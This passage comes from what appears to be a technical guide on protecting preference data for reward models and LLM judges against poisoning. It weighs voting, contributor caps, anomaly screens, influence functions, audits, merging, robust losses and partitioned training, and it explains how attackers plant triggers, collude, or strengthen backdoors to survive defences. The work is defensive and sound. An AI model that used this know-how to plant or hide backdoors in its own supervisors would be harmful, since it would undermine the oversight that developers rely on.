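Many labelling projects also mix in questions with known answers. If 25 of 500 tasks are known-answer questions that honest annotators always get right, an annotator who reverses 42 of the 500 labels at random has about an 11% chance of passing all 25. So these questions are good at catching careless annotators and those who spread their dishonest labels widely. They will almost never catch someone who is dishonest only when a secret trigger appears, because the company doesn't know the trigger and cannot put it in the questions.

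### Several labels for each pair

The company could collect three labels per pair and keep the majority's choice. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators always give the wrong label, the rest are always right, and the company draws three independently. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are dishonest:

$$P = 3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

If each label independently has a probability $p = 0.05$ of being wrong, the majority of three labels is wrong with probability $0.007125 + 0.000125 = 0.00725$, or 0.725%. Collecting three labels triples the cost of labelling. Majority voting can also discard a reasonable minority view, so the company should store all three labels and not just the majority label.

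The calculation fails if annotators collude, because the three labels are no longer independent. If the firm gives each batch to a fixed team of three, and 5% of the teams are dishonest, the majority is wrong for 5% of pairs. The two extra labels per pair then give no protection, though they use two thirds of the labelling budget. Letting annotators choose their tasks is also dangerous. With three labels on each of the 30,000 pairs, each of the 60 annotators labels 1,500. Two colluding annotators could choose the same 1,500 pairs and outvote the third annotator on every pair.

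| Colluding annotators out of 60 | Wrong majorities if they choose their tasks | Expected wrong majorities with random assignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 51 |
| 3 | 2,250 | 151 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 298 |

Three annotators are 5% of the 60, and they form a majority on 151 pairs, or 0.50% of the total. The figure is lower than 0.725% because nobody labels the same pair twice, which matters in a small group. With random assignment, four colluders are needed to exceed the 212 pairs in Rando and Tramèr's experiment, whereas a single annotator could do it if each pair had only one label. Four might still be too few for a backdoor, because only wrong majorities on prompts with the trigger would help the attackers.

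A cheaper option is to collect a second label on a random tenth of each annotator's work. Suppose honest annotators disagree on a quarter of pairs. An honest annotator with 500 pairs would have about 12 or 13 disagreements among the 50 relabelled. An annotator who had reversed 212 clear-cut labels would have about 28, which should attract attention. But if six annotators split the 212 reversals, each would have only about 15 disagreements, which could easily happen by chance.

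### Capping each contributor

A cap on pairs per contributor limits the damage from a dishonest account even if nobody notices it. If the company accepts at most 42 pairs from each contributor, about 0.1% of the update, an attacker needs at least six accounts to supply 212 pairs.

This strict cap would be expensive. To label its 30,000 pairs, the firm would have to recruit, train and verify at least 715 annotators instead of 60. An attacker might also find it easier to get hired among 715 than among 60. If verification is weak, one person could open the six accounts in an afternoon.

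The cap also has to cover all the data still in use, since an account that supplies 42 pairs a month would pass 212 in its sixth month. The company could set a low cap on pairs that the same person wrote and labelled, and a higher one on pairs with a second, randomly assigned labeller. That would keep the number of annotators more manageable than one strict cap on all pairs would, while still restricting the contributions that are easiest to poison.

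### Annotators who submit AI work as their own

All these calculations treat each annotator as a separate judge, which is wrong if several of them are consulting the same chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowdworkers to summarise research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for AI-written text to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the figure at about 30%. Asking workers not to use language models and making the models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, roughly halved that figure. The AI-assisted summaries were high-quality but resembled one another.

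These estimates are three years old and concern writing. The rate among people who label preference pairs in 2026 could be higher or lower, and it is harder to measure because a click leaves no text to examine. If 30% of annotators took their choices from the same chatbot, and three randomly chosen annotators labelled each pair, at least two of the three would give the chatbot's choice on 21.6% of pairs. The chatbot would then decide the majority label for those pairs, even though nobody had planned it.

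Signatures don't reveal when an annotator copies labels from a chatbot, because the annotator's own account submits them. The company can give a sample of tasks to popular chatbots and look for annotators who agree with one of them far more often than their colleagues do. High agreement is a reason to talk to the annotator, but it doesn't prove copying, because a careful person may agree with a good model. It may be better to permit some AI assistance and have annotators record which model they used. The company could then treat all labels from one model as coming from a single contributor and cap them.

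### Separate data for the supervisor and the model it trains

Developers often use the same preference data to train a reward model and to fine-tune the language model it will supervise. Baumgärtner and colleagues report that using separate data for each can weaken an attack. In their experiments, a reward model trained on clean data seldom picked the attacker's answers while these were in the minority. They suggest taking the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning data.

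The test simulated this defence. The researchers did not train the language model on the answers that the clean reward model had chosen, so the eventual effect of separation is unknown. The answers also came from a model that had already been through the fully poisoned process, which may have made the defence look worse than it is.

Separating the data protects the supervised model more than the supervisor. If the attacker's pairs go into the reward model's half, they still corrupt the reward model. The attack then spreads only if the language model sometimes produces the answer the attacker wants by itself, which Baumgärtner and colleagues expect mainly for very common names. To get even this benefit, the company would have to divide the data by contributor, because a random split would put a dishonest annotator's pairs in both halves. Either way, each model has less data to learn from.

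### Official guidance and standards

The NSA's voluntary guidance is the most practical of the official documents for someone carrying out an update. It calls for new validation whenever an operator introduces new data or user feedback. NIST surveys attacks and defences, with more attention to what fails. It recommends access controls and provenance records against targeted poisoning, but only to reduce some of the risk, and calls such attacks notoriously hard to defend against.

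In the European Commission's text of the EU AI Act, *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data and pre-trained components. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The article does not prescribe signatures, hashes or any other method. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it applies from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The article would probably not cover a judge that only helps to train a general chatbot, but it would cover a safety classifier built into a high-risk product as part of that system.

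Standards bodies are filling in some of the detail. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard adopted in December 2025, has 13 principles, including tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, and documenting data, models and prompts. CADE reports that national standards organisations formally reviewed and approved it, which gives it more weight than the technical specification it was based on. A second European standard is still a draft. Its scope, quoted in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, repeats Article 15's wording on data poisoning. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists a public consultation on the draft that ended on 15 July 2026. ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on threats to AI systems, also covers data poisoning, and ISO (2026) lists it as in the final steps before publication.

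NSA's advice is much stronger on tampering with files than on dishonest annotators. It doesn't cover separating prompt writers from labellers or limiting how much data each contributor can supply. NSA recommends adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, which may not work if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. It also proposes distinguishing drift from poisoning by how quickly the change happens, on the grounds that attackers usually cause abrupt changes. An operator using this test would probably mistake poisoning for drift if an annotator added 20 bad pairs a month, because the change would be gradual.

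## Screening the update data for poison

A dishonest annotator's labels can have valid signatures, so the operator also has to examine the pairs' contents. A screen automatically scores each pair for how suspicious it looks and flags those above a threshold. The operator then deletes the flagged pairs or sends them to a person for review.

Suppose the hypothetical company's April update has 212 poisoned pairs among 42,500, and its screen catches 90% of poisoned pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. The screen flags 191 poisoned pairs and misses 21. It also flags about 2,114 of the 42,288 good pairs, so only about 8% of its flags are right:

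$$\frac{0.9 \times 212}{0.9 \times 212 + 0.05 \times 42{,}288} \approx \frac{191}{2{,}305} \approx 0.083$$

If the company deleted everything the screen flagged, it would lose 11 good pairs for every bad one.

The 21 missed pairs might do little harm. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) poisoned the same harmlessness comparisons as Rando and Tramèr, but used them to train chat models by direct preference optimisation. When the attacker poisoned 0.5% of the data, choosing the most influential pairs, the trigger made a model's answers more harmful by 2.46 points on a reward model's scale after five passes through the data. With 0.1% poisoned, or about 43 pairs, the increase was 0.54 points. Those were chat models, however, and in the simplified reward model 20 unopposed pairs were enough to create a strong preference.

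Screens have caught 90% or more of crude poison. Against better-disguised poison, most published tests report far lower figures.

### Comparing labels with a trusted judgement

One way to screen the update data is to label the new pairs with a frozen reference, an unchanged copy of a validated supervisor, and flag any pair where its label differs from the one in the data. This should work best when the poisoned labels are plainly wrong, such as when an annotator marks a harmful answer as the better one.

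Poisoned labels are hard to pick out because the reference also disagrees with many honest ones. Suppose it agrees with honest labels 73% of the time, as one of Rando and Tramèr's clean reward models did, and an attacker reverses the labels of 212 randomly chosen pairs. The reference would disagree with about 155 of the reversed labels but also with about 11,418 honest ones, so only 1.3% of its flags would be right. Flagging only confident disagreements would produce fewer false alarms but miss poison in close comparisons, which Wang and colleagues' attacker looked for.

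*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested screens based on reward scores against poisoned preference data for image generators. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6% of poisoned pairs. Some of the other statistical detectors in the same test did worse than flagging pairs at random.

A related screen looks for pairs with a high training loss, meaning that the model assigns their labels a low probability. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried this with a model trained on data that was 5% poison. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest loss missed most of the poison. Removing low-loss pairs instead caught about 60% of the poison that the attacker had chosen for its influence, but did not work well on randomly chosen poison. The high-loss screen probably failed because the model had already learned the trigger, so the poisoned labels no longer produced a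 high loss. The operator should therefore calculate the loss with a model that has not trained on the update set.

Even a clean reference is unreliable when the update is meant to correct it. If the company is retraining its March judge because it rewards flattery, that judge will disagree with honest labels that penalise flattery. And if the March judge already has a backdoor, it will agree with new poison that uses the same trigger.

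### Looking for unusual words and text

A word-frequency screen compares how often each word appears in the update set and in a reference set, then flags prompt-answer pairs containing words that are much more common in the update set. It works only if the poison repeats something that clean data seldom contains. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) ran such a screen on a public dataset whose poisoned examples contained a nonsense word, and it caught all of them without a false alarm. The check takes very little compute, so there is little reason to leave it out. It has to cover both prompts and answers, because the trigger may be in either.

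Word counts might also help detect a campaign to promote a brand. Baumgärtner and colleagues consider their poisoned pairs hard to detect because the rewritten answers closely resembled the originals in wording and meaning. A reviewer would have no reason to object to one friendly mention of Coca Cola. But all 2,000 pairs they added to the smaller dataset mentioned the chosen name, which would put it in more than 4% of the pairs. Comparing counts of company names with the previous month's would probably have exposed the increase. An attacker who needs only a few dozen pairs, or who promotes a name that is already common, could still go undetected.

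More elaborate anomaly detectors learn what ordinary text looks like and flag whatever departs from it. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them on instructions, responses and both together, and had a language model rate the quality of each example. Most of these configurations found no poisoned examples. The poisoned examples were relevant, well written and contained nothing harmful, so they were not anomalous in any way the detectors could measure. Using a writing style or sentence structure as a trigger, as in Tong and colleagues' experiments, could cause the same difficulty.

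### Clustering and spectral methods

A language model represents each text as an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar texts. Clustering methods divide the embeddings into groups and look for a small, separate group that might be poison. Spectral methods find the direction $v$ in which the embeddings vary most, and give each example a score for how far it lies from the average $\bar{e}$ in that direction:

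$$s_i = \left(v^\top (e_i - \bar{e})\right)^2$$

Here $e_i$ is the embedding of example $i$. The operator removes the examples with the highest scores. The method assumes that the poison differs from the clean data in one consistent way, and that this difference is among the largest in the data. Researchers developed it on image classifiers, where a trigger can become one of the strongest signals in the final layers. Preference pairs vary in subject, length and tone, and any of these may affect the embedding more than a one-word trigger in the prompt.

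Pathmanathan and colleagues tested the spectral method with 5% poison, ten times the share in the April example. The embeddings of poisoned and clean pairs did not separate. The researchers also clustered the gradients, which show how each example would change the model's weights. The clusters that were mostly poison contained one to five examples each, so removing them would have made almost no difference.

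Those tests used chat models. The evidence so far on reward models is discouraging, even though a backdoor could conceivably stand out more clearly in a model that has to produce only one number. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) examined reward models under several kinds of disturbance, including a planted trigger, and reports that the difference between ordinary and disturbed pairs was nearly invisible in the models' raw internal states.

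### Features from sparse autoencoders

The researchers could see the difference when they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that translates a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to ideas a person can recognise, such as refusing a dangerous request. The researchers trained a small classifier on the differences between the features of the two answers in each pair. The classifier could then detect pairs where the disturbance had reversed the reward model's preference.

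Such a classifier needs known examples of the disturbance to learn from. It would be useful for finding pairs that activate a known trigger, but much less useful for an unknown one.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used features to score preference pairs directly. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons and extracted 16,384 features from each. They ranked the features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected answers, asked GPT-4o which of the top ones concerned safety, and kept 32. The score for a pair is:

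$$\text{score} = \frac{\Phi(h^+)}{|T^+|} - \frac{\Phi(h^-)}{|T^-|}$$

$\Phi$ adds up the activity of the features linked to safe behaviour and subtracts the activity of those linked to unsafe behaviour. The first term of the score is $\Phi$ for the chosen answer and the second is $\Phi$ for the rejected one, each divided by that answer's length in tokens. A low score suggests that the annotator preferred the less safe answer.

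Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's safety score on a public test from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing a random 4% gave safety scores of 93.0 and 94.3, respectively. The gains came from cleaning ordinary data with its usual mistakes, so they show that filtering out low-scoring pairs removes unhelpful ones, but not whether it would remove planted ones.

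The same scores would also be useful to an attacker. When Shi and colleagues reversed the labels of the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety score fell to 83.1, while its general chat score barely changed. An operator should therefore keep the pairs' scores private. The operator may also be able to detect this attack, because reversing a label swaps the two terms in the formula and changes the sign of the score. The most damaging pairs would then have some of the lowest scores in the file, provided the operator calculated them with a reward model that had not trained on the poison. An experiment on planted pairs would be needed to confirm this.

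### Influence functions and data attribution

Influence functions start from a fault in the model's behaviour and estimate which training examples contributed to it. For a training pair $i$, the influence on the loss over a trusted validation set is

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i$$

where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the pair's own loss, $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ is the gradient of the validation loss, and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse on the trusted examples. Calculating $H^{-1}$ exactly is impossible for a large model, so every practical method approximates it.

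Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to reward-model data. They took 15,000 helpfulness comparisons and reversed some labels to favour longer answers in one experiment (6.56% of labels) and more flattering answers in another (4.17%). Given one altered pair and one unaltered pair, the method ranked the altered pair as more suspicious about 80% of the time for length and 71% for flattery. Guessing would give 50%, and methods based on distance or on the model's uncertainty reached about 60%. Influence functions also caught more of the altered pairs than GPT-4o did at the same false-alarm rate.

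They then used the method on the original, unaltered dataset. People who checked the 100 most suspicious pairs considered 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. Reviewers using the method would therefore find about three and a half times as many mislabelled pairs in the same time. But 38 of the 100 suspicious pairs had correct labels and 15 were ties, so deleting all of them would have been a mistake.

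The results depended on having the right validation set. To find a bias towards length, Min and colleagues needed trusted examples in which the better answer was short. As few as 50 were enough, but when the trusted examples came from a different dataset, the 80% fell to 62%. The operator therefore has to suspect a particular fault and have examples that would reveal it. An operator who doesn't know a secret trigger can't supply such examples, and validation pairs without the trigger don't show how the model behaves when it appears.

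Testing several suspicions takes little extra time. Preparing 100,000 pairs took 11 hours, and the influence calculation then took about a minute and a half. The company could prepare its data once and run separate checks for length, flattery, political bias and favouritism towards its own products.

Hidden traits are a harder test, because a person reading the data sees nothing related to the trait. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, used lists of numbers that gave a model a preference for one animal. They ran the attribution methods knowing which animal to look for, which a real defender seldom would. One method, EK-FAC, approximates an influence function. A simpler method checks only whether the gradient of a training example points in the same direction as the gradient of the unwanted behaviour, and a variant subtracts the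 average result for other animals.

EK-FAC worked well on a 3-billion-parameter model with a preference for dogs. The highest-ranked 30% of the examples produced the whole effect, and training on only the lowest-ranked ones left the model naming dogs less often than it had before this training. The ranking was much less useful for elephants on the same model. On a 7-billion-parameter model, ranking whole examples was almost useless except with dogs. EK-FAC's ranking of whole examples had no detectable effect in three of nine combinations of model and animal. The researchers could not find a consistent explanation for these differences.

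All the methods did better when the researchers kept each example but blocked the model from learning from selected tokens in it. A judge that learns to write explanations could use this approach, but a standard reward model could not use it in the same form, because its loss comes from the scores of two complete answers. The operator would have to keep or drop whole pairs, which was the less reliable option in these experiments.

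### Review by a language model

An operator can also ask a language model to read the update set and flag suspicious pairs. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini look through 1,000 examples for suspicious themes and then remove every example that matched one. It caught all the examples with the nonsense word. It also flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset and 6% of the other examples in the poisoned one, partly because some of those were objectionable for different reasons. At 6%, the company would have about 2,537 false alarms in its April data.

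The reviewer did better when the researchers told it how an attack worked. It then removed all the poison from two datasets that contained no nonsense word, with hardly any false alarms. In one of them, the word-frequency screen had found nothing. Language models can therefore recognise a theme that word counts miss, if the theme is visible in the text. The reviewer should not belong to the same family as the supervised model, which wrote most of the answers. It also needs protection against pairs that contain instructions addressed to it.

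### Poison that survived eleven defences

*Phantom Transfer* describes a poison of the same name that none of these methods reliably removed. The poisoned data were short, ordinary replies to general requests, with no visible connection to the subject that the trained model came to favour. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named that subject as its favourite after training on poisoned data to which each defence had been applied. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

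| Defence applied to the data | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a random 10%, for comparison | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, using a clean version of the same data | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Language-model review | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language-model review, with the attack explained | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
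| Paraphrasing every reply | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| SPECTRE, a refined spectral method | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Isolation forest, an outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on examples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The paper's count of 11 defences appears to include the random removal. Word counts and language-model review flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about as many as they flagged in clean data. Paraphrasing lowered the average on this model from about 60% to 33%, more than the "marginal reductions" the paper describes, though the figure for the UK went up. An operator could not easily paraphrase preference pairs, because rewriting both answers might remove the difference the annotator was judging. Paraphrasing would also not correct a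 false label.

The test was unusually hard for the clustering and outlier methods because every example in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority from which the poison could stand out. The researchers also calculated the embeddings with a separate general-purpose model rather than the model they were training. In an experiment with a trigger, paraphrasing and the fully informed reviewer both failed even though half of the data was clean. The researchers did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

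How far this applies to a supervisor depends on how the supervisor is trained. The experiments trained models to imitate replies. A judge trained to imitate written explanations learns in much the same way, so its operator should take the result seriously. A reward model learns from the difference between two answers, so a hidden trait that both share mostly cancels out. The attack also depended on the poison's share of the data, which makes 212 such examples among 42,500 a small threat. Preference labels can also carry a hidden trait, as Magistrali and colleagues found using text written by the student model. A filter that checks only the text could not find that trait, because it lies in which answer is labelled as better.

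### Keeping the new cases

Anomaly screens treat unusual pairs as bad, but operators often retrain a supervisor because unusual cases have appeared. Suppose a new tax law takes effect in April, and 400 of the company's pairs concern it. Their vocabulary is new, their embeddings lie far from the rest, and the March judge's verdicts often differ from their labels. A screen that discards the most unusual 5%, or 2,125 pairs, could delete all 400. The new judge would then be no better than the old one at judging answers about the law. Those 400 pairs are less than 1% of the update, and test pairs collected before April would not reveal that they were missing.

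Shi and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Their reward models improved most when they removed 4% of the pairs, and removing more, up to 10%, gave smaller gains. They suggest that heavier removal also discards rare but informative boundary cases, which help the model generalise.

The company can avoid much of this loss by reviewing flagged pairs before deleting them. Checking all 2,305 flags from the first example would take about 77 hours a month at two minutes a pair. If that is too much, the company can count the flags by subject before deleting anything. When a screen has flagged most of the pairs on one subject, someone needs to find out whether the subject is new or the labels are wrong.

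### Auditing a batch before training

In an audit, trusted people relabel some of the pairs without seeing the original labels. The numbers below apply to the hypothetical company, where honest annotators disagree on about a quarter of pairs. Another operator would first have to measure its own disagreement rate.

1. **Write down the rejection rule.** A team that sets the rule after seeing the results will be tempted to set it where the batch passes.
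2. **Draw 400 pairs at random from the whole update.** These give an estimate of overall label quality that does not depend on anyone's suspicions.
3. **Draw 50 more from each risky contributor.** New annotators, those close to their cap, those whose work the screens flag unusually often and those whose accounts a breach may have exposed all qualify. With ten such contributors, this adds 500 pairs.
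4. **Mix in the flagged pairs and hide their history.** Reviewers should see the prompt and the two answers in random order, without the original label, the contributor's name or the reason for the check. Otherwise they may simply look for faults in the flagged pairs and trust the rest.
5. **Group the disagreements** by contributor, source, subject and shared words. Scattered disagreements are normal. A group in which the reviewers reject nearly every label is not.

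With the 2,305 flagged pairs included, the reviewers would have about 3,200 pairs to label, or 107 hours of work.

The random sample can reveal widespread problems but is poor at finding small attacks. Honest labels would produce about 100 disagreements among the 400 pairs, and more than 126 in only about one audit in a thousand. Setting the limit at 126 would usually catch a delivery in which someone had reversed a fifth of the labels. But a random 400 would contain only about two of the 212 poisoned pairs, too few to raise the count noticeably.

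The contributor samples are much more sensitive. An honest annotator would have 22 or more disagreements among 50 pairs in about 0.3% of audits, while one who had reversed 212 clear-cut labels out of 500 would reach that number in about 98%.

If six annotators split the 212 poisoned pairs between them, no single annotator would stand out, but grouping pairs by shared words could still expose a trigger. The company already collects second labels on a tenth of each annotator's work, which would include about 21 of the poisoned pairs. The second annotator would disagree with nearly all 21, compared with about five disagreements expected by chance. This works only if someone groups the pairs by the right feature, which is easy for a rare word and difficult for a writing style.

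A reasonable rule would be to drop all of a contributor's pairs after 22 disagreements in 50. The company would reject the labelling firm's whole delivery if 400 random pairs from it produced more than 126 disagreements, if two contributors failed the 50-pair test, or if pairs with reversed labels from different contributors shared a word or subject. Two dishonest annotators may have accomplices whom the audit missed, so removing only the pairs already found could leave poisoned pairs in the data. The company should store a rejected delivery for investigation but keep it out of this update and all later ones.

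An attacker who plants triggers in examples and leaves the labeling to honest annotators would pass this audit, because the reviewers would agree with the labels.

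## Training and testing the new version before it replaces the old one

Some poisoned data can pass an audit, so the operator should train the new version in a way that limits the influence of a few bad pairs. Before replacing the old version, the operator can compare the two and search the new one for backdoors.

### Repairing a poisoned judge

Tong and colleagues tried three repairs on their poisoned 7-billion-parameter judges. They put five worked examples, with reasons for each verdict, into the judge's prompt. They trained the judge further on clean data, because new training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. They also tried model merging, which averages the weights of two models fine-tuned from the same starting model:

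$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B$$

$\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the two sets of weights, and $\alpha$ was 0.5. One of the merged judges was pointwise and the other pairwise. Both were trained on data that was 10% poisoned, with a rare word as the trigger. The table shows how often the attacker's model got the top score from the pointwise judge or won the pairwise judge's comparison.

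| Judge and attacker's access | No repair | Worked examples | Further fine-tuning | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, web poisoning | 1.25% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Pointwise, malicious annotator | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pointwise, full access | 93.8% | 75.0% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Pairwise, web poisoning | 31.2% | 32.5% | Not reported | 46.2% |
| Pairwise, malicious annotator | 25.0% | 27.5% | Not reported | 12.5% |
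| Pairwise, full access | 95.0% | 93.8% | Not reported | 58.8% |

Merging worked best on the pointwise judge. Under full access, it also raised clean accuracy from 45.0% to 53.8%, while further fine-tuning lowered it to 35.0% and using worked examples lowered it to 25.0%. Merging reduced attack success to near 0% only for the pointwise judge, although the paper's summary reports this result without that limit. Under full access, the attacker's model still won 58.8% of pairwise comparisons after merging, compared with 22.5% before any poisoning.

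Under full access, adding worked examples to the prompt raised the pairwise judge's clean accuracy from 53.8% to 85.0%, but the attack still succeeded 93.8% of the time. An operator who tested the judge only on ordinary inputs would have thought the prompt had repaired it.

Each percentage in these results comes from 80 test prompts, so zero successes are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3.7%. Tong and colleagues report the repairs only for the rare-word trigger, although the malicious annotator's most effective trigger was a writing style, and they did not test larger judges. An attacker who expects merging may also be able to prepare for it, since BadMerging, a 2024 paper they cite, describes backdoor attacks designed for merged models.

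Merging a poisoned reward model with a clean one might stop a backdoor from working, but an attacker could defeat this by making the backdoor stronger. Suppose the poisoned model normally scores harmful answers 3 points below harmless ones, but adds 4 points to the harmful answer when the trigger is present. The harmful answer then leads by 1 point, and the predicted probability of preferring it is 73%. Merging halves the trigger's bonus to 2 points but leaves the 3-point penalty unchanged, because both models have it. The harmful answer is now 1 point behind, and the probability falls to 27%. If the attacker had planted a bonus of 8 points, the harmful answer would still lead by 1 point after merging.

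Real networks don't add up their preferences this neatly, but the example helps in choosing which models to merge. If both models learned the same backdoor, averaging leaves the 4-point bonus intact. The March and April judges are therefore a poor choice to merge if the company trains both on all its old pairs. Two judges trained on pairs from different contributors would be better. The merged judge has new weights, so the company has to test it like any other new version.

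### Losses that give unlikely labels less weight

A wrong label pushes hard on a reward model that already ranks the answers correctly. Developers can reduce this effect by changing the loss. One option is to assume that a share $\varepsilon$ of labels are wrong:

$$L_\varepsilon = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln\sigma(\Delta) - \varepsilon\ln\sigma(-\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}$$

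The loss for a pair is lowest when the model gives its label a probability of $1-\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 5%, the best gap between the two answers' scores is 2.94 points, and the model gains nothing by becoming more certain. This limit helps with scattered mistakes but does little to stop a backdoor. If all 212 labels on prompts with a secret word favour the harmful answer, and no other labels oppose them, the model can still learn to prefer that answer with 95% probability.

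Another option is a bounded loss, such as $1-\sigma(\Delta)$. Its gradient with respect to the gap $\Delta$ has magnitude $\sigma(\Delta)\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which becomes very small when the model's scores strongly contradict the label. Suppose the March judge is a reward model that scores the harmless answer 5 points above the harmful one, and a poisoned label marks the harmful answer as better. The gradient's magnitude is 0.993 with the ordinary loss and 0.0066 with the bounded loss, about 150 times smaller.

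This protection depends on starting from a model that already ranks the answers correctly. A reward model that starts with no preference has a gap of zero, where the bounded loss pushes with a strength of 0.25, so the poison can shape the model's preferences early in training. The bounded loss also weakens the effect of honest corrections. If the March model strongly prefers flattery, labels that penalise flattery will barely change it. The company could use the ordinary loss for corrections that trusted reviewers have confirmed and the bounded loss for everything else.

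Methods that clean noisy preference data have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues argue that such methods, including COBRA, fDPO and InfoRM, rely on aggregate statistics and may overlook subtle but valuable labels. A company that uses such a method should check that the new version has still learned the rare cases that prompted the update.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of models whose scores or verdicts the operator combines. Suppose four reward models give an answer 1 point and a fifth, which has a backdoor, gives it 9. The mean is 2.6, but the median is 1. Taking the lowest score also gives 1, but it lets a single poisoned model block any answer by scoring it low.

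The ensemble helps only if most of its members are free of the backdoor. If the company trains all five models on the same 42,500 pairs with different random seeds, each learns from the same 212 poisoned pairs, and all five may give the answer 9 points. Their scores would then be close, so checking for disagreement would not reveal the backdoor either. To protect against poison, the members must learn from different people's data.

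### Partitioned training

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this idea into a guarantee. They divided a training set into $k$ non-overlapping groups, trained one classifier on each, and used the label with the most votes. A fixed rule assigned each example to a group based only on the example's content, so an attacker could not move existing examples by adding new ones. Adding or removing one example therefore changes only one group and at most one vote.

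If the winning verdict has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the number of changed groups that cannot alter the result is

$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 if it would lose one. Suppose the company trains 51 judges on separate groups and they vote 40 to 11. The formula gives 14. Even if 14 judges switched from the winner to the runner-up, the vote would be 26 to 25 and the verdict would stand. Fifteen switches would reverse it.

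Levine and Feizi count poisoned examples, but a dishonest annotator can supply hundreds, spread over many groups. The company can instead put everything from one contributor into the same group. Each contributor can then affect only one vote, however many bad pairs they submit, so 14 dishonest contributors cannot change a 40 to 11 verdict. The company has to assign contributors to groups by verified identity before it sees any data. Otherwise an attacker could open accounts until enough of them landed in different groups.

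*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses* points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, except those whose triggers would fool the model even without poisoned training data.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) also lists related designs, such as bagging, in which each model learns from a random subset and the guarantee holds only with a certain probability. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) keeps a guarantee that holds with certainty but reuses each example in several models, which can strengthen the guarantee.

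A guaranteed verdict can still be wrong, because the guarantee means only that the 51 judges would have reached the same verdict if those 14 contributors had submitted different data. It applies to each verdict separately, so a vote of 26 to 25 has no protection. It also requires repeatable training, which Levine and Feizi achieved by sorting the data and fixing the random seeds. It does not protect against anyone who can influence every group, such as the labelling firm, the staff who merge the file or the supplier of the starting weights.

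### What partitioning costs

As the number of groups grows, each model learns from less data, so accuracy falls. The table shows Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. The guarantee is the number of changes that could be made to the training data with at least half of the test images still classified correctly.

| Groups | Accuracy, separate training | Guarantee: images added or removed | Accuracy, shared features | Guarantee: labels changed |
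|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |

When the classifiers were trained separately, increasing the number of groups from 50 to 250 weakened both the guarantee and the accuracy, because the individual classifiers became too inaccurate to agree. In the version with shared features, all the classifiers used a representation learned from all the unlabelled images, and only the labels were split into groups. Accuracy then hardly fell. But this version assumes that the attacker changes only labels, so it would not cover an annotator who also writes prompts.

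Fifty-one groups would be too many for the hypothetical company, which has 60 annotators. Most groups would contain only one annotator, so most judges would learn one person's habits from about 833 pairs. With 15 groups, each judge would have four annotators and about 2,833 pairs, but even a unanimous vote would withstand only seven dishonest contributors.

Fifteen groups would also let the company have different annotators write and label each prompt. If an annotator's prompts went to labellers in other groups, that annotator could affect several votes. Each group would have four annotators, so the other three could label a member's prompts without weakening the guarantee.

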